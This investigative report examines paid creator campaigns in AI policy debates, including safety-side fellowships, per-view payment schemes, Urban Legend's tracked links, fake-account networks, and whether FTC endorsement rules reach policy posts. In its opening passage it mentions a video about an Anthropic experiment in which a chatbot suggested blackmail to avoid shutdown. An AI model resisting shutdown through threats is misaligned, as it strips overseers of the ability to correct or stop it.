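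The rule, as The Philadelphia Inquirer describes it, requires a subject but not an opinion, so a fellow could apparently meet it with videos arguing that fears of AI are overblown. But the training encouraged the opposite view. At the closing event, Ladish said he got strangers in bars and airports to listen by telling them, "I think we might all die." Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, talked about a video on an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. It reached 10 million views after Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a word he justified with a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The fellows learned that the most frightening detail they can support with a source may bring the largest audience, and a creator can apply that lesson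 without a sponsor's instruction.

One fellow, Janet Oganah, makes a different argument for recruiting outsiders. She posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly about AI and work, to an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora. "Being in San Francisco makes you realize who is not in the room," she said. Her followers might not otherwise hear from AI safety groups, so they have more need to know who is behind a message, as do the followers of Build American AI's family influencers.

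The programme gets no score because it has not been established what Frame told its fellows about disclosure or how much it paid them. Disclosure would be useful even if the fellows wrote every word freely. When a book reviewer suddenly spends most of two months on AI, her followers will probably assume she has become interested in it. They would see the change differently if they knew the fellowship required it.

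### Explainable and the Center for AI Safety

Akshyae Singh, who led Frame, also runs an intermediary called Explainable, which turns AI safety research into material for small creators. In *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program*, Singh (2025) asked donors for up to $55,000 to recruit about 100 creators, most with between 10,000 and 100,000 followers. He listed CAIS, ControlAI and a research group called Apart Research as partners whose topics Explainable distributed. Ten creators had already made more than 15 videos, with over a million views in total. One video was about whether AI would choose Christians or atheists. A video like that popularises a research finding and may not argue for any policy, so not all of this work is advocacy.

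The proposal is unusually open about price. Explainable would count a video's views after seven days and pay as follows:

| Views after seven days | Payment |
|---|---|
| 5,000 to 50,000 | $100 |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | $200 |
| More than 100,000 | $400 |

Singh expected half the videos to fall in the lowest band and a fifth in the highest, which works out to an average of $190 per video. One $5,000 fee from SM4 would pay for 26 videos at that average. Like a per-click fee, the scale pays more for videos that draw larger audiences.

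Singh also said that Explainable writes briefs with talking points, visuals and "narrative hooks", lets creators present the material in their own way, and reviews each video before publication. Singh said the review is for accuracy, and researchers have reason to worry about a 60-second summary of a technical paper. Still, the briefs and reviews resemble SM4's sample wording and Xomad's review of drafts.

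The proposal does not mention telling viewers about the payment, so Explainable's videos cannot be scored either. A label would also need careful wording, because "paid partnership with Explainable" would name only the intermediary if CAIS paid Explainable to spread its research. The planned expansion may never have happened, since donors had pledged nothing six days before the deadline.

CAIS may have wanted its own network of creators. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is manufacturing our AI anxiety?", 2026), a Chinese commentary, describes a job advertisement that CAIS posted in June 2026 for a social media and community manager, at $120,000 to $160,000 a year. In it, CAIS called public awareness the biggest single bottleneck in AI safety. The person hired would "build the amplifier network" by contacting creators and clippers, people who cut long videos into short ones for reposting. The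 commentary presents this as an assembly line for public opinion. The advertisement is much weaker evidence than that suggests, because it shows only what CAIS hoped to do, and none of the duties Huxiu lists is paying creators. The partnership with Explainable remains the best evidence that CAIS's research has reached audiences through paid creators, but it does not show how much CAIS paid, if anything.

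### What the money buys

Singh projected a cost of $3.90 to $5 per thousand views and gave $10 to $30 as the usual range for traditional advertising. The saving depends on most videos getting many views, because a video with only 5,000 views would still earn its creator $100, or $20 per thousand.

Chen and Abramovitch's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers*, from September 2025, compares channels by minutes watched rather than views, because a glance and an hour each count as one view. It calculates the minutes from YouTube's data on views and viewing times, adjusts them for audience quality, message fidelity and message alignment, and divides the result by the money spent. If "alignment" means agreement with the movement's message, a donor who chose channels this way would have a reason to prefer creators who share the donor's opinions. None of the three adjustments reflects whether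 viewers knew who had paid.

Mox, which ran Frame with Singh, claims about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar in its pitch *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*. That is consistent with Singh's projection of $4 to $5 per thousand views if people watched a short video for thirty seconds on average. A thousand views would then come to 500 minutes, or 100 to 125 minutes per dollar.

*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to Chen and Abramovitch, argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. The objection applies especially to ControlAI, which sent SciShow's viewers to a page for political action. The number who signed up would show more about the episode's effect than its 1.8 million views do.

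### Protect What's Human

FLI also runs a much larger campaign for the general public, Protect What's Human. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced in February that the campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting with a six- or seven-figure sum in each of five states: Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The announcement justified the campaign partly by citing the "massive resources" that political committees opposed to regulation were spending. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs) describes two of the campaign's 60-second advertisements. In one, a narrator says that "our hands built America", and the closing text reads "Protect what's human, regulate AI." Neither account mentions paid creators.

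The claim that the campaign recruited people comes from a Huxiu commentary, which describes a sign-up page run by People First, an American marketing agency. According to the commentary, the agency sought construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, and the page repeatedly mentioned hard work, family, faith and freedom. The $8 million was the ceiling for the whole campaign, but the commentary's summary wrongly describes it as money for recruiting ordinary people to spread the message. The commentary itself reports that $1.2 million went to television, streaming and social media advertising in North Carolina. It is unknown how much, if any, went to creators.

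People First works mainly for Democrats and progressive causes, and it organised a large online event for creators who supported Kamala Harris in 2024. In *2026 Election Guide*, written for campaigns, Dunger, Cheney and colleagues at the agency recommend using creators who don't usually discuss politics to reach independents and moderates, and giving those creators key messages instead of scripts. "Creator content works best when it doesn't feel like advertising," they write. If the commentary describes the sign-up page accurately, an agency with Democratic clients was looking for people who could speak about faith and freedom. Build American AI also recruited across the political divide, but in the opposite direction.

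People First's general terms, as they stood in 2025, would have applied to such work unless the campaign set its own. The *Tutorial Videos* page says creators will be paid only if "The paid partner has been adequately disclosed". A separate guide, *DOs and DONTs*, adds that joint posts with brands must follow the Federal Trade Commission's disclosure guidelines. Withholding the fee is a strong way to enforce disclosure, and none of the industry's known offers includes a similar condition.

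The same terms give the sponsor close control. Creators submit every video and caption for approval, make whatever changes People First or the sponsor requires, and may not alter a caption afterwards. They must keep the post up for a year and leave its comments open. A creator who makes the requested edits but still does not get approval receives 20% of the fee. These rules are in tension with the guide's warning against "micromanagement".

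People First also forbids creators from revealing confidential information, which it defines to include "the Sponsor's identity", and warns that they could face legal action if they do. The contract also lets creators use the sponsor's name and tag its accounts in approved content, so the ban can be reconciled with the demand for disclosure. A creator could name the sponsor in a post if the approved caption did so, but could not otherwise tell followers or a reporter. The sponsor would in effect decide whether viewers learned who it was. A caption that named FLI would score two, while one that named only "Protect What's Human" would leave viewers to look up who was behind the slogan.

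No post by a creator paid through this campaign has come to light, so there are no posts to score. The payment window described in the commentary, 10 to 15 business days, matches People First's normal practice. However, the commentary says follower count did not matter, while People First usually asks for at least 1,000 followers. The recruitment is plausible, but the only source for it is hostile.

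### Sabine Hossenfelder's offer

The harshest terms attributed to anyone on the safety side come from an offer that the creator refused. On 5 September 2026, Sabine Hossenfelder, a German theoretical physicist with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about being offered money to tell viewers that AI would kill them. According to Huxiu, a lobbying firm offered her a high fee but would not say who was funding it. The firm had already written the script, which specified the papers to cite, the warnings to repeat and how frightened she should look, and she could change little of it. Hossenfelder also said that other sponsors pay for optimism about AI and that most such deals stay hidden.

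This account is second-hand and omits the fee, the firm's name and any response from an AI safety group. With no funder identified, nobody can fairly attribute the offer to ControlAI, FLI or CAIS. The client might have been one of them or a donor acting alone, or the firm may have been recruiting creators before it had a client. One refused offer also can't show that most deals go undisclosed, although Hossenfelder may have had other reasons for saying that they do.

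If Hossenfelder had accepted those terms, she could have told her viewers that someone had paid her and that the script was not her own, but not who the sponsor was, because the firm had not told her.

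## How can undisclosed payments be found, and how common are they?

Hossenfelder's offer became public because she turned it down. A creator who accepts such an offer and posts without a label has little reason to mention it later. Anyone looking for undisclosed payments therefore has to rely on other evidence of the deal, such as a leaked brief, a spending report entry or a tracking link. The most detailed search for such payments in AI policy so far used tracking links.

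### The Urban Legend links

A nonprofit called The Midas Project runs the investigative site Model Republic. In November 2026 its reporter Philip Dowdell traced the links behind the 80-odd X accounts that had promoted Nvidia's chip sales and other mostly pro-industry causes for over a year. Dowdell concluded that an influencer marketing firm called Urban Legend had organised the posts, most of which showed no sign of payment.

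The evidence comes from what happens when a reader clicks on one of the links:

1. The post contains a shortened link from Bitly, a service that turns long web addresses into short ones.
2. The short link usually sends the reader to an address at mycreator.studio, which carries a code for the creator and the campaign.
3. That address forwards the reader almost instantly to the article. In many cases the final address includes a tag that names "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.

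The reader sees only the article, but whoever runs mycreator.studio can count the clicks that each creator brings in. Tracking clicks is routine online, though it is unusual that an intermediary does it here instead of the site where the reader ends up.

Dowdell identified the intermediary as Urban Legend on two grounds. First, many of the tracked links end in the tag "urban_legend", and none includes another source's name without Urban Legend's. Second, older links from the domain exc.to were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021, the year mycreator.studio was registered. In 2022 Wired identified exc.to as a domain that Urban Legend used in its campaigns, and one creator who used exc.to links confirmed having a contract with the firm.

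The evidence of payment is the contract that creators accepted, which appears in an archived copy of the code for Urban Legend's web app from December 2023. Under its terms, creators "will be paid fees for Conversions", meaning clicks, sign-ups, donations or similar actions that the firm can track. Kaya Jones, who had shared more than a hundred tracked links, including some about AI, also posted "Wanna be a paid influencer?" with a referral link to Urban Legend's website.

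### What the campaigns promoted

Dowdell found over 8,000 posts with links that ran through mycreator.studio. Most had nothing to do with AI, but at least two dozen campaigns did, each promoting a different web page. The latest ended on 10 November 2026.

The campaigns most often attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" and out of step with the Trump administration, or defended the administration's position on China and AI chips. One promoted a page called "Woke AI Exposed", and another promoted an article that praised the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a step towards American dominance in AI. Others shared an interview with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the company's letter on open-weights AI (models that anyone can download and run). Most of the rest opposed regulation or otherwise favoured the industry.

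Three of the promoted articles favoured caution about AI or took a pro-safety position. This is not very surprising, because Urban Legend seems to work for clients who disagree with one another. If someone who wanted stricter rules paid for those three campaigns, they used the same largely unlabelled channel as the industry's supporters.

Some of the articles were probably also advertising. Trending Politics, a conservative site, filed four of its five promoted pieces under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Lyceum, a site that launched in June 2026, published several policy editorials without a byline in its first two months, and an Urban Legend campaign promoted all of them. The article praising the H200 sales appeared without a byline on Upward News, which sells "native editorial advertisements", ads written to resemble its own articles. Urban Legend created its first link to the piece within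 two and a half hours of publication.

Creators paid per click can choose their own words, but here the argument is in the linked article, so the sponsor controls the argument without scripting the posts. A reader who clicked to learn more would land on a page that the same client may have bought.

### How strong the evidence is

The links prove that the creators had a tracked relationship with an intermediary, almost certainly Urban Legend. Each link carries a code for a particular creator, which is hard to explain if the creators had come across the same articles on their own.

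Payment is likely, but no one has documented it for any single post. The contract dates from 2023, and its terms may have changed since. Because the fee depends on conversions, a post whose link nobody clicked may have earned nothing. The chance of a commission still has value, and a reader would want to know about it.

The clients are mostly unknown. The one post that carried an ad label mentioned Build American AI, which is good evidence about that campaign but weak evidence about the others. Nvidia stood to gain from posts favouring chip sales to China, but that does not show it paid for them. The White House, which had approved the sales, also stood to gain.

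Urban Legend declined to comment. Trending Politics, Lyceum and Upward News did not respond to Dowdell's questions. If the creators were paid, most of their posts disclosed none of the four facts, whereas Build American AI's lifestyle creators disclosed one by writing "ad".

Some news coverage was less careful than Dowdell, who had written that the creators were "likely" paid. Udinmwen (2026), in *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, stated payment as fact in the headline. The article's summary also said that all of the 80-odd creators promoted chip exports, although the campaigns covered two dozen different pages. Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, used an equally firm headline but put "allegedly" in the summary. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*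 had similarly called SM4's campaign "secret" despite the ad labels.

### Innovation Council Action

Several of the Urban Legend campaigns are connected to Innovation Council Action, the nonprofit aligned with the Trump White House. Some promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the group's senior policy adviser. Innovation Council Action may have paid for that promotion, but the payer could also have been the publications that ran the articles or an outside admirer of Schachtel's work.

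Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found a Utah company filing that lists three directors of Innovation Council Action. Two of them, Mark Woolway and Brian Murray, are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm founded by David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI and opposes most regulation of it. The third, Chris Applegate, appears to be a political consultant close to Vice President JD Vance. A Craft spokesperson said the firm had not donated to the group and was not involved in it, and that employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Innovation Council Action did not respond.

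Hashim also reports that the $100 million the group pledged for the midterm elections never materialised. The group set up a political committee and dissolved it without raising or spending anything. The pledge therefore doesn't belong in any total of AI election money, and there are no committee reports that could show a payment to Urban Legend. The Midas Project has separately compiled evidence that a paid campaign amplified some of Innovation Council Action's videos. Together with the Schachtel articles, this makes the group a plausible client of Urban Legend, but nobody has published an invoice or a contract.

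### The investigators' own interests

The Midas Project is a party to the wider dispute. It describes itself as a watchdog that monitors AI companies and counters "corporate propaganda", and it helped lead a petition accusing OpenAI of abandoning its safety mission. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, wrote the report on the seven Florida posts. Much of the published evidence about suspected industry campaigns therefore comes from one small organisation.

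In an account of The Midas Project's finances from 2024 on the funding site Manifund, Johnston said that most of the money had come from individual donors. The largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn, one of the safety movement's large donors. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, a target of several Urban Legend campaigns. These details predate the 2026 investigation and do not show who paid for it. The Midas Project says on its donation page that it refuses direct corporate contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, as well as gifts from those companies' leaders. That policy would not rule out a grant from a fund whose backer owns shares in such a company.

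These interests could affect which campaigns The Midas Project chooses to investigate, so its cases do not show that undisclosed payment is mainly an industry habit. The interests matter less to the evidence about the links, because Dowdell published the underlying data and other people can check where a link leads. But tracking links reveal only some kinds of deal, since a grant from the Future of Life Institute or a flat fee from SM4 need not involve a link.

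### Matching words and timing

Investigators can also look for posts that resemble one another too closely. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston 2026), published by Model Republic, did this with posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill from Florida Republican Brian Mast that would have Congress review exports of advanced AI chips to adversaries much as it reviews arms sales. Conservative influencers began attacking the bill on 15 January 2026, the day after President Trump formally approved the H200 sales. More than a dozen, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, used suspiciously similar language.

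As in Florida, allies may have shared talking points without being paid. The case for payment is stronger when the creators have worked together for money before. The Texas Tribune (2023) reported that Influenceable, the firm Johnston suspected in Florida, recruited young conservatives to promote films and political campaigns without disclosing the business relationship. After a networking event that the firm sponsored in Fort Worth, about a dozen influencers promoted a film about human trafficking and then defended the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton. That history makes the suspicion about Florida more reasonable, but it does not show that anyone paid for those seven posts.

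Searching for matching text may also turn up accounts that don't belong to creators. Johnston's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, also published by Model Republic in November 2026, describes over 400 accounts that posed as ordinary people, among them a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. The accounts had posted thousands of times since November 2025, mostly against limits on chip exports. Nvidia said it had recently become aware of them and had tried without success to identify their source. A disclosure rule for creators would do nothing about this network, because the speakers are invented. Investigators therefore have to establish that an account belongs to a real person before asking who paid that person.

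### Leaks, filings and tax returns

Leaked briefs, such as SM4's and Xomad's, are better evidence than any pattern in the posts, but finding them depends on luck. They usually come from people who refused the work, and so can describe the offer but not what happened to the creators who accepted. Confidentiality agreements, like the one in Wisconsin, make leaks rarer. Political Wire's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers* (2026) quotes a New York Times report in which creators said some campaigns had asked them to conceal the payments.

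Spending reports can reveal payments even when nobody involved is willing to talk. They showed that Tom Steyer's campaign paid Carlos Eduardo Espina $100,000. Linzer and colleagues also report that California's Fair Political Practices Commission investigated posts in which influencers did not disclose that Steyer's campaign had paid them, and closed the case without fines. But spending reports are much less useful when donors give through a nonprofit such as Build American AI or Public First Action. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to super PACs.

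Nonprofits also file a public annual tax return, Form 990, which lists the five highest-paid contractors that received more than $100,000. A large contract with an agency such as SM4 could appear there, but the individual creators would not. A nonprofit that uses the calendar year can file its 2026 return as late as November 2027, a year after the midterm elections.

Prosecutors can find out more because they can demand bank records and private messages. In September 2024 they alleged that several right-wing influencers had unwittingly worked for a covert Russian operation (Suderman and Swenson, 2024, *Right-wing social media influencers were duped*). If the allegation is right, those influencers could not have disclosed their real funder because they didn't know who it was. Prosecutors used their powers in this case because they suspected a crime by a foreign government. They are unlikely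 to put the same effort into investigating an American nonprofit that pays for an unlabelled video about state AI laws.

### Why software struggles with political posts

Computer scientists have tried to automate the search. They usually start with posts that creators have labelled as advertisements, remove the labels, and train a program to recognise what remains, such as brand names, product photographs, discount codes and sales language. The program then searches unlabelled posts for the same features.

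*Computational studies in influencer marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 69 studies. Most aimed to help advertisers, for example by matching brands with suitable influencers, and few dealt with whether influencers comply with the law. More than two thirds did not mention the influencers' industry, such as fashion or lifestyle. For 73% of the studies, the data were unavailable to other researchers, so they cannot easily test the studies' programs on new kinds of content.

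A program trained on product advertisements is likely to do badly at detecting paid political posts. A paid post against a state AI law may not mention a brand, product or discount code, and it may use the same slogans as thousands of unpaid posts. Researchers could train a new program on labelled political posts, but they would have few examples, and these would come from creators who disclose their payments. Creators who hide payments may write differently.

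False alarms are another problem. If 1,000 out of 100,000 posts about AI law are paid, a program that catches 90% of the paid posts and wrongly flags 5% of the unpaid ones would flag 900 paid posts and 4,950 unpaid ones. About 85% of the flagged posts would be unpaid. Such a program might help a reporter decide where to look, but publishing its list would be unfair to the creators who weren't paid.

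A far-right outsider won the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election, and the Constitutional Court annulled the result, citing suspected manipulation and possible foreign interference. *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) describes preliminary evidence of at least one undisclosed TikTok campaign in that election, in which creators with small followings promoted an ideal candidate without naming anyone. A program that searched posts for a candidate's name would have missed that campaign.

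### What platforms withhold

Platforms hold records that would make undisclosed payments easier to detect, including which accounts act together and how their systems spread a post. Outsiders have been losing access to such data. In 2024, for example, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool journalists and researchers used to follow public posts.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request internal data from the largest platforms. Goanta and colleagues explain that this right is hard to use because researchers must specify the data they want without knowing what a platform collects. They must also show that the study concerns a "systemic risk" in the EU, which the law illustrates with examples but does not clearly define. The request goes through the regulator in the country where the platform is established, often Ireland, and the platform can then ask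 for changes. A study of American creators posting about American state laws would be hard to fit into this procedure.

Even complete access to platform data would not reveal every payment. A platform can track money that passes through its own systems, such as the virtual gifts that TikTok viewers buy for livestreamers, but it has no record of a bank transfer from an agency to a creator unless one of them reports it.

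### How common is non-disclosure?

The best figures come from commercial advertising. In a sweep whose results the European Commission published in February 2024, consumer authorities checked the posts of 576 influencers and found that 97% published commercial content, but only one in five consistently disclosed it. *How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2023) studied more than 100 million Twitter posts and estimated that 96% of the sponsored ones carried no disclosure.

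The Commission's 80% is a share of influencers, while the Twitter study's 96% is a share of posts. An influencer who labelled nine advertisements out of ten still failed the Commission's test, so its result doesn't mean that 80% of advertisements are unlabelled. The Twitter study estimated which posts were sponsored, without contracts to check against. If some of those posts came from enthusiastic customers who weren't paid, the true rate would be lower than 96%. Rates also vary by country, and a ten-year study of Instagram linked the differences to national law.

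Neither figure can be applied to AI advocacy, because both concern the promotion of products and brands, where regulators have told creators for years that they must disclose. Creators may be less aware of any duty to disclose when the subject is a bill in Congress. But a political sponsor may worry more about a scandal than a consumer brand would, and insist on a label, as People First's terms do.

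To calculate how often paid AI advocacy goes undisclosed, researchers would need a list of paid posts compiled without regard to whether they were labelled. Most of the known cases were not collected this way. Anyone can search for posts marked "ad", as the posts by Build American AI's lifestyle creators were, but unlabelled posts are found only through a leak or a suspicious pattern. The Urban Legend data come closest to such a list, because the tracking links reveal both labelled and unlabelled posts. Dowdell reports that most of the AI posts did not mention sponsorship and identifies only one that was labelled as an ad. If the creators were paid, non-disclosure was therefore very common in those campaigns, but the campaigns all came from one firm that worked mainly with right-wing accounts on X.

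## Do the Federal Trade Commission's rules apply?

The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) disclosure rules probably do not cover most paid posts about AI policy, so a creator who hides a payment for one has not necessarily broken the law. The FTC enforces the federal ban on deceptive advertising, and its rules, the best-known disclosure rules in the United States, cover paid praise for products in detail.

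Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC explains how it applies section 5 to paid recommendations in its Endorsement Guides. The Guides appear in the Code of Federal Regulations (Title 16, Part 255), but they are not regulations. In the notice adopting the FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), the agency described them as interpretations of the law that help advertisers comply voluntarily. To win a case, the FTC must prove that the conduct violated section 5 itself, including that the hidden connection was material. The government's online copy, eCFR's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), shows that the July 2023 text was still current in June 2026.

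### What the Guides require

The Guides apply to endorsements, meaning advertising messages for a product that consumers are likely to take as the views of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser doesn't have to recommend anything in words. In one example, a developer pays a student to livestream a new video game, and the student endorses it by appearing to enjoy it.

A material connection is a tie between the endorser and the seller that might affect how much weight the audience gives the endorsement. Money, free products, family relationships, early access and the possibility of payment can all count. If a post promoted a product, a creator whose fee depended on clicks, as in Urban Legend's contract, would therefore have a connection to disclose even if nobody clicked.

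Endorsers must disclose the connection if "a significant minority" of the audience does not understand or expect it. A film star in a television commercial for food need not disclose her fee, because viewers assume she is paid. Viewers are less likely to assume that someone was paid for a social media post. In published answers to common questions, FTC staff reject the argument that everyone knows influencers take money. Some creators recommend products only because they like them, and some of the audience may not know that other creators have paid deals.

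Creators do not have to disclose how much they were paid. During the 2023 revision, one commenter argued that they should, because differences in pay might affect which products they promote. The FTC replied that it was not convinced that not knowing the amount generally misleads consumers.

Whether creators must name the sponsor depends on the post. FTC staff think that "#ad" at the start of a post would usually work, but they advise naming the sponsor when its identity is unclear and would matter to consumers. In one of the staff's examples, a game company pays a YouTube network to arrange reviews, and the network wants to label them "sponsored by" itself. Staff say this would not be good enough, because many viewers could think the network is a neutral party. A product review labelled "paid partnership with Explainable" would have the same problem.

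For products, the Guides require creators to disclose a payment the audience wouldn't expect and often the sponsor's name, which are the first two of the four facts. They don't generally require creators to reveal who funds the sponsor. They address the sponsor's control only indirectly, by requiring the script to match the creator's honest opinion and real experience. The creator doesn't have to disclose that the sponsor wrote it. In a product advertisement, the words "I just learned" in Build American AI's sample wording would have to be true.

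### Disclosure in a video

A disclosure must be "clear and conspicuous", which means difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. If a creator makes a recommendation both visually and aloud in a video, the creator should show the disclosure on screen and say it aloud. On social media the disclosure should be unavoidable, so viewers should not have to click "more" or visit a profile page to find it.

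Many common disclosure practices fall short of this standard. FTC staff consider a notice in the text under a TikTok video very unlikely to be enough, because the print is small and easy to miss among everything else on the screen. A notice in a YouTube description is not enough on its own. People who stop watching early miss a notice at the end of a video. For a sponsored segment, the best place is just before the endorsement or at its start, while a livestream lasting several hours needs repeated notices. A platform's built-in label may also be inadequate, as in one of the Guides' examples, where the label appears for five seconds in small white letters against a light background.

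Every post needs its own disclosure, because viewers may not have seen the earlier ones. If Carlos Eduardo Espina had been promoting a product instead of Tom Steyer, his single mention of the arrangement would not have covered his later posts.

### Who is responsible

The advertiser, the agency and the creator can all be liable for a missing disclosure. The advertiser should tell creators what to disclose, check that they do so and act if they don't. The FTC kept the monitoring requirement after a commenter on the 2022 draft of the Guides objected that it was unreasonable. An advertiser that hires an agency remains responsible, and the agency must also train and monitor the creators it pays and directs. FTC staff say their cases usually focus on advertisers and agencies, although they may act against a creator who has ignored warnings.

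A case can end with an order to change the practice and return money to consumers. The FTC can also seek civil penalties from anyone who has received formal notice that a practice is deceptive and then engages in it. In 2023 the maximum penalty was $50,120 per violation.

Build American AI, SM4 and the creators could all be held responsible for omitting the sponsor's name if the same rules governed the campaign. Neither an agency nor a creator could avoid the duty to disclose by leaving it to the other.

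### Why most policy advocacy falls outside

On whether the Guides cover political advertisements, FTC staff say only that the FTC "doesn't have jurisdiction over political advertisements," and they do not define the term. None of the more than 50 examples in the Guides concerns a paid opinion about a law. The limits of the FTC's jurisdiction therefore have to come from the statute and the Constitution.

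Section 5 deals with commerce, and the FTC accepts that its authority covers only commercial speech. In 2023, a commenter wanted it to ban all purchases of fake followers. The agency replied that buying followers to mislead potential clients is deceptive, but that it has no power over people who buy them out of vanity. Someone paid to argue that Congress should override state AI laws has a commercial motive, but the message does not ask viewers to buy anything.

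The Guides define "product" to include "any product, service, brand, company, or industry", so a creator can endorse a whole industry without recommending anything in particular. Read alone, that wording could cover a good deal of pro-AI advocacy, but the Guides only interpret section 5 and cannot give the FTC power over speech that the statute does not reach.

Nonprofits are also harder for the FTC to regulate. The Act covers corporations, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023) limits to those organised to carry on business for their own profit or that of their members. In *Community Blood Bank of Kansas City Area Inc v. Federal Trade Commission* (1969), a federal appeals court ruled for the blood bank but declined to exempt all nonprofits regardless of what they do. In 1999, in a case about the California Dental Association, the Supreme Court held that the FTC can regulate a nonprofit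 that provides substantial economic benefits to its profit-making members.

The FTC therefore probably has jurisdiction over a trade association such as the Data Center Coalition, but it has none over an ordinary charity. Build American AI is harder to classify. The donors to its parent super PAC include an investment firm that invests in AI, but donating to a group is different from belonging to an association that serves its members' businesses. Even if Build American AI is exempt, the exemption protects only the nonprofit itself. Creators and agencies such as SM4 could not rely on the exemption, because Section 5 also covers individuals and ordinary companies.

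The First Amendment sets a further limit, because it protects political speech more strongly than commercial speech. Two Supreme Court cases show how hard it can be to tell the two apart. In 1980 the court held that New York could not stop Consolidated Edison, an electricity company, from enclosing leaflets in favour of nuclear power with its bills. The company had a financial interest in the subject, but it was still taking part in a public debate. In 1983 the court treated a condom maker's pamphlets about venereal disease as commercial speech because they were advertisements, they referred to the company's products and the company had an economic motive. None of these features alone would have been enough. The court also warned that advertisers should not escape the rules on misleading product claims by mentioning public issues.

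Neither case involved a requirement to disclose a payment, which is a lighter burden than a ban. Congress might be able to require such disclosure in policy posts, subject to constitutional limits, but the FTC cannot extend its authority by rewriting the Guides.

### Why the sources disagree

Linzer and colleagues write that the FTC's guidance for influencers "doesn't apply to political partnerships". In *Defining Online Paid Content*, Nichols and Spencer say that creators who take money to promote a perspective often have to disclose the payment, but they are describing national rules in general and identify no American rule that covers policy posts. Their statement can be true of other countries without contradicting Linzer and colleagues.

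Judging by the primary texts, Linzer and colleagues are right about most paid posts on AI policy. Their wording is a little too broad, because calling a deal political does not determine whether the Guides apply. For example, a company that paid for a video praising its chatbot could not avoid the Guides by adding a sentence about Congress.

*Consumer Protection, Voter Deception*, a student law review article, divides paid creators into consumer influencers, whom the FTC regulates, and political influencers, who come under the Federal Election Commission. That division works for creators who endorse a product or a candidate. But a video that opposes state AI laws and mentions no candidate fits neither category well, and perhaps neither agency requires a disclosure on it.

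### The aspartame letters

The closest precedent is a set of warning letters that FTC staff sent in November 2023 to two trade associations and 12 dietitians and other health influencers. That summer, according to the National Agricultural Law Center, the World Health Organization (WHO) had published findings of "limited evidence" that the sweetener aspartame might cause cancer. The American Beverage Association then apparently paid ten of the influencers to promote aspartame's safety. One of them, Stephanie Grasso, called a WHO recommendation "clickbait based on low quality science".

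FTC staff told Grasso that the "#ad" and "Paid partnership" label on her posts might be inadequate (FTC 2023). The videos contained no disclosure. The "#ad" was in the sixth or seventh line of the description, where viewers would generally have to click to see it, and the platform's label was too easy to miss. The posts also didn't name the association, so viewers "might not understand that the sponsor is promoting the sale of aspartame".

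Like many of the AI campaigns, this one paid creators to take a side in a public controversy on behalf of an organisation that viewers could not identify. But Grasso's followers could buy or avoid drinks containing aspartame, and FTC staff tied their objection to those sales. Congress has also given the FTC specific authority over false advertising for food. The letters were only warnings. Staff told Grasso that the posts "may be" deceptive and asked for a reply within 15 working days, so the letter does not show whether a court would have agreed.

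In 2026 the FTC invited comments on two petitions from Andrew Gonzalez for new disclosure rules. The first concerns AI systems that companies use for commercial profiling and price manipulation (Federal Register, 2026), and the second concerns indirect car loans (PolicyRisk, *FTC Petition*, 2026). Neither is about creators, so granting them would not bring paid posts about AI policy any closer to regulation.

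### A post praising an AI product

If an AI company pays a creator for a TikTok video about using its chatbot to plan family meals, the Guides plainly apply, because a business is paying someone to recommend its product to consumers. The creator must have used the chatbot as the video implies, and should say aloud and on screen that the company paid for the video. Tagging the company would not be enough, since people also tag brands they simply like.

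FTC staff apply the same principle to criticism. A creator with a deal to endorse one brand should disclose it when attacking a competitor. This could matter for the Urban Legend campaigns that called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke". If a rival AI company paid for those posts, the FTC could argue that they were commercial attacks on a competitor. That argument would be much weaker if the client was a political group. The client is unknown, so it is unclear how the posts should be classified.

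The duty to disclose does not extend to everything a paid creator says afterwards. A creator with a $500,000 contract to promote Microsoft's software should disclose it even in an unpaid post recommending that software on another platform. If the same creator posts an unpaid opinion about whether Congress should override state AI laws, the FTC's Endorsement Guides probably do not require disclosure.

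### A nonprofit's post about "American-made AI"

A nonprofit might pay a lifestyle creator to say that the country should invest in "American-made AI". Build American AI's posts, including Melissa Strahle's, carried an ad label but not the sponsor's name.

The best argument for applying the Guides is that their definition of "product" includes an industry. A cheerful video about how AI keeps a busy family organised, ending with a line about building it in America, looks much like an advertisement for the American AI industry. The FTC would still have to show a connection between the creator and a seller, and Build American AI sells nothing. The American Beverage Association does not sell drinks either, but FTC staff could point to members that do. With Build American AI, the FTC would have to prove that the group was promoting particular companies' sales and not just a policy its donors favour.

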